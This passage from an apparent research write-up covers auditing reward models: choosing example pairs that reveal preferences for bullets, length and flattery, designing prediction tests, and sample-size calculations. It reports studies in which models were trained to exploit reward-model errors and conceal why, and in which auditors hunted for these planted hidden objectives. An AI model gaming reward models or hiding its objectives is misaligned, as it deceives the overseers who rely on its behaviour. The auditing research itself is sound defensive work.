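| Wrong, longer, more flattering, has bullets | Correct |

The response the grader prefers has bullets in all four comparisons, and no other property appears in every winner. Among the 33 comparisons the surrogate gets right, the winner has bullets in only 13. To confirm that the grader rewards bullets, the auditor uses double rewriting to compare versions with and without them, and the version with bullets scores 0.5 higher each time. A surrogate with all four features can then match the grader on all 38 comparisons.

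In a real pool, the mispredicted pairs might share several properties by chance, and the auditor would have to test each property by rewriting. The auditor should also set aside some prompts at the start, because a feature found by studying mistakes will explain those mistakes.

SCOT's method of deleting implied constraints reduces the 38 comparisons to five:

| Winner | Loser | Lead |
|---|---|---|
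| Correct | Wrong, longer, more flattering | 0.1 |
| Correct | Wrong, more flattering, has bullets | 0.1 |
| More flattering, has bullets | Longer | 0.2 |
| Wrong, longer, has bullets | Correct | 0.2 |
| Longer, more flattering | Has bullets | 0.2 |

None of these is a minimal pair, so a reader has to infer even the simplest preferences. To learn that flattery helps, for example, the reader must combine the third pair with the fifth, and few people will work this out from examples. If F, B and L are the weights of flattery, bullets and length, the third pair shows that F + B − L is positive, and the fifth shows that L + F − B is positive. Their sum is 2F, so F is positive.

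The auditor therefore starts with four minimal pairs, one for each feature, and then shows the five trade-offs, for nine pairs in total. Each feature wins at least one trade-off and loses at least one, which guards against the mistake passengers made when they saw only one kind of merge. A language model can write the pairs on nine different subjects, and the auditor checks that the grader still picks the expected winners.

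### The held-out prediction test

A literature search found no study comparing how well selected and random examples help people understand a text reward model. In such a study, people would read some examples and then predict the reward model's choices on new pairs.

Readers can score well on poorly chosen test pairs without learning anything from the examples. In the audit above, 26 of the 38 comparisons are between a correct response and a wrong one, and the grader prefers the correct one in 24. Someone who has never seen an example and always picks the correct answer would be right 92 percent of the time on these. The test therefore needs pairs on which the reward model disagrees with ordinary human preferences. The auditor can identify them by asking several people who know nothing about the reward model to vote for the better response in each pair.

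A test with only such pairs would have the opposite problem, because readers could get every answer right by choosing the response they like less. Half the pairs should be disagreements and half agreements, so that readers score 50 percent whether they always follow ordinary taste or always go against it. Reward models also differ, as Fein and colleagues found with length, so the auditor has to find the disagreements separately for each model.

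The test prompts must be new. The differences between responses should not all come from the language model that wrote the examples, because readers might learn to recognize that model's habits. Wang and colleagues used rewriting models from three companies for their final checks, because a preference that appears with all three is less likely to be a side effect of one model's rewriting.

The auditor assigns readers at random to four groups:

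- Selected examples: the nine chosen pairs, with the winners marked.
- Random examples: nine pairs drawn at random from the same pool, with a different draw for each reader.
- Feature list: the four features and their relative weights, with no examples.
- Both: the feature list and the nine chosen pairs.

Comparing the first two groups shows whether the selection helped. Comparing the last two shows whether examples add anything once readers have a list. All groups should get the same study time. Each reader can also predict a few pairs before studying, to show how well people do without any information.

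*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is a useful precedent, though it used a delivery task instead of text. It compared three groups that judged the same pairs of behaviors. Each participant studied a detailed example, practiced with feedback and then judged 50 pairs. When the researchers excluded an inattentive participant, a replacement judged the same pairs, so the groups stayed comparable. In a prediction test, readers should get no feedback on the test pairs, because every revealed answer would be another example.

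Readers also rate how likely each prediction is to be right, from 50 percent for a guess to 100 percent for certainty, so their confidence can be compared directly with their accuracy.

### How many answers the test needs

Suppose readers of selected examples are right 75 percent of the time and readers of random examples 60 percent. The number of independent answers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

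where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With 0.75 and 0.60, the formula gives about 150 answers per group.

Three readers who answer 50 questions each do not provide 150 independent answers, because someone who misunderstands the reward model will make the same mistake repeatedly. If each reader gives m answers, and any two answers from the same reader have a correlation of c, the number of answers needed is larger by a factor of

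1 + (m − 1)c

With 50 answers per reader and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 5.9, so each group needs 885 answers, or 18 readers. With 20 answers per reader, each group needs only 435 answers but 22 readers. At that correlation, each group needs at least 15 readers, however many questions each reader answers.

Answers to the same pair are also related, because some pairs are easy for everyone. The auditor should use at least 150 different pairs and distribute them equally across the groups. Half must be disagreements. If disagreements are as common as the 39.4 percent that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, the auditor needs about 190 candidate pairs to find 75 disagreements.

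Expecting a difference of 15 points may be optimistic. Several effects in the robot and movie-review studies were only a few points, and telling 65 percent from 60 percent takes nearly 1,500 independent answers per group. Making several comparisons also increases the number needed. If the auditor plans three and corrects for this, each group needs about 200 independent answers even for the 15-point difference. Naming one main comparison in advance requires fewer answers, and the obvious choice is to compare selected examples with random ones.

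### Tests with a planted preference

Nobody knows everything a real reward model prefers, so an ordinary audit has no complete list to check its findings against. To test auditors against a known answer, researchers can plant a preference and check whether the auditors find it. Wang and colleagues injected artificial biases to check how many their search would recover. Most other recent tests plant the preference in a language model instead of a reward model.

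Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test with human auditors. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and not to admit why. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

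Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After an initial period, each team received one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviors with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The others made their breakthrough when they found the documents about reward models. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the problem.

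*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of this model so that others could test auditing methods on it. *Diff Mining* (2026) searches for planted objectives by looking at differences in the scores a model gives to tokens. Its list of suspicious tokens for a model with the 52 beliefs included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Both point to the topics of planted beliefs, but "Kotlin" doesn't reveal that the belief is about reward models penalizing one particular feature of Kotlin code.

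In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery and opposition to AI regulation, in 56 versions of a language model. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the version being tested to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent.

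The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behavior. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A method that finds planted preferences may therefore do much better or worse on natural ones.

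A test of examples should report the accuracy of all readers rather than that of the best one, since one of many readers may do well by chance. *Distill to Detect* (2026) argues similarly against concluding that a model has a bias whenever any one of many audits reports one. If a single audit raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, at least one of 30 independent audits will do so 79 percent of the time. The paper instead reports the share of audits that find the same preference. In one case, 28 of 30 found a planted preference for owls, even after further training on math problems.

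None of these tests measured whether people can predict a reward model's choices after seeing selected response pairs. Planted preferences would be a good way to test this. A researcher could train several copies of a reward model, each with a different extra preference, and leave other copies unchanged to see how often auditors report a preference that isn't there. Auditors would choose the examples without knowing which copy they had, and readers would then take the prediction test. If readers failed, the researcher would know whether the auditor had missed the preference or the readers hadn't learned it from the examples.

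### When the surrogate fits but readers do not improve

In the first kind of failure, the surrogate predicts the reward model well, but readers of the selected examples do no better than before. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar gap in AuditBench, where tools that surfaced good evidence often failed to help the agent. They give three reasons. The agent sometimes didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it. Other tools distracted the agent from approaches that would have worked. The agent also misread good evidence, mistaking a model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation for flattery even when summaries described it clearly.

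A reader could likewise see a response with bullets win and conclude that the reward model rewards clear explanations. Comparing the four groups helps locate the problem. If readers do well with both the list and the examples but not with the examples alone, those who saw only the examples probably failed to identify the features. Captions or more minimal pairs may help. If readers with the list alone do as well as those with both, the examples aren't adding anything.

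If no group improves, readers may be unable to judge the features in new responses or to weigh them against one another. The auditor can find out which by asking readers about individual features, such as which response is correct or which is longer. Readers who answer these questions correctly but still predict the wrong winner are having trouble weighing the features.

### When readers improve only on familiar prompts

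Readers may also improve only on prompts like those in the examples. To detect this, the auditor needs enough test pairs from both similar and different prompts to measure accuracy on each kind.

If readers predict the reward model poorly on unfamiliar prompts, the surrogate's accuracy on those prompts indicates the cause. If the surrogate also predicts poorly, the reward model probably behaves differently there, as Skywork-V2-8B did with lists in how-to guides. The auditor then needs a new surrogate and new examples for those prompts, or should limit the claim to the familiar ones. If the surrogate still predicts well, readers have probably tied a general rule to the subject of the examples. Someone who saw bullets preferred only in recipe examples may think the preference applies only to recipes. Showing the same trade-off on several subjects should help.

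### When confidence rises without accuracy

The third kind of failure is easy to miss, because readers will report that the examples helped. Suppose they are right 60 percent of the time before and after seeing the examples, but their average confidence rises from 60 to 90 percent. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Readers who always say 60 percent get

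0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Readers who always say 90 percent get a Brier score of 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50 percent, so these examples have done harm even though accuracy hasn't changed.

One possible cause is that the examples confirm what readers already believed. Their confidence will then rise on disagreement pairs too, where they still predict their own preference. Another is that readers have settled on a wrong explanation. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gives an example in which an AI auditor examined a model with a planted age bias. Without an extra tool for steering the model, the auditor scored 3.00 to 3.33 out of 5 in every run. With the tool, it pursued the idea that the model linked bipolar disorder to lithium, never tested the patient's age, and scored 1.00 every time.

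After the test, the auditor can ask human readers to explain briefly what they think the reward model prefers, then show them pairs on which their explanation and the surrogate predict different winners. For example, if a reader thinks the reward model likes clarity, the next pair could compare a clear paragraph with a confusing list. The reward model's choice would give the reader a reason to reconsider, and the auditor can then test the reader again on new pairs.
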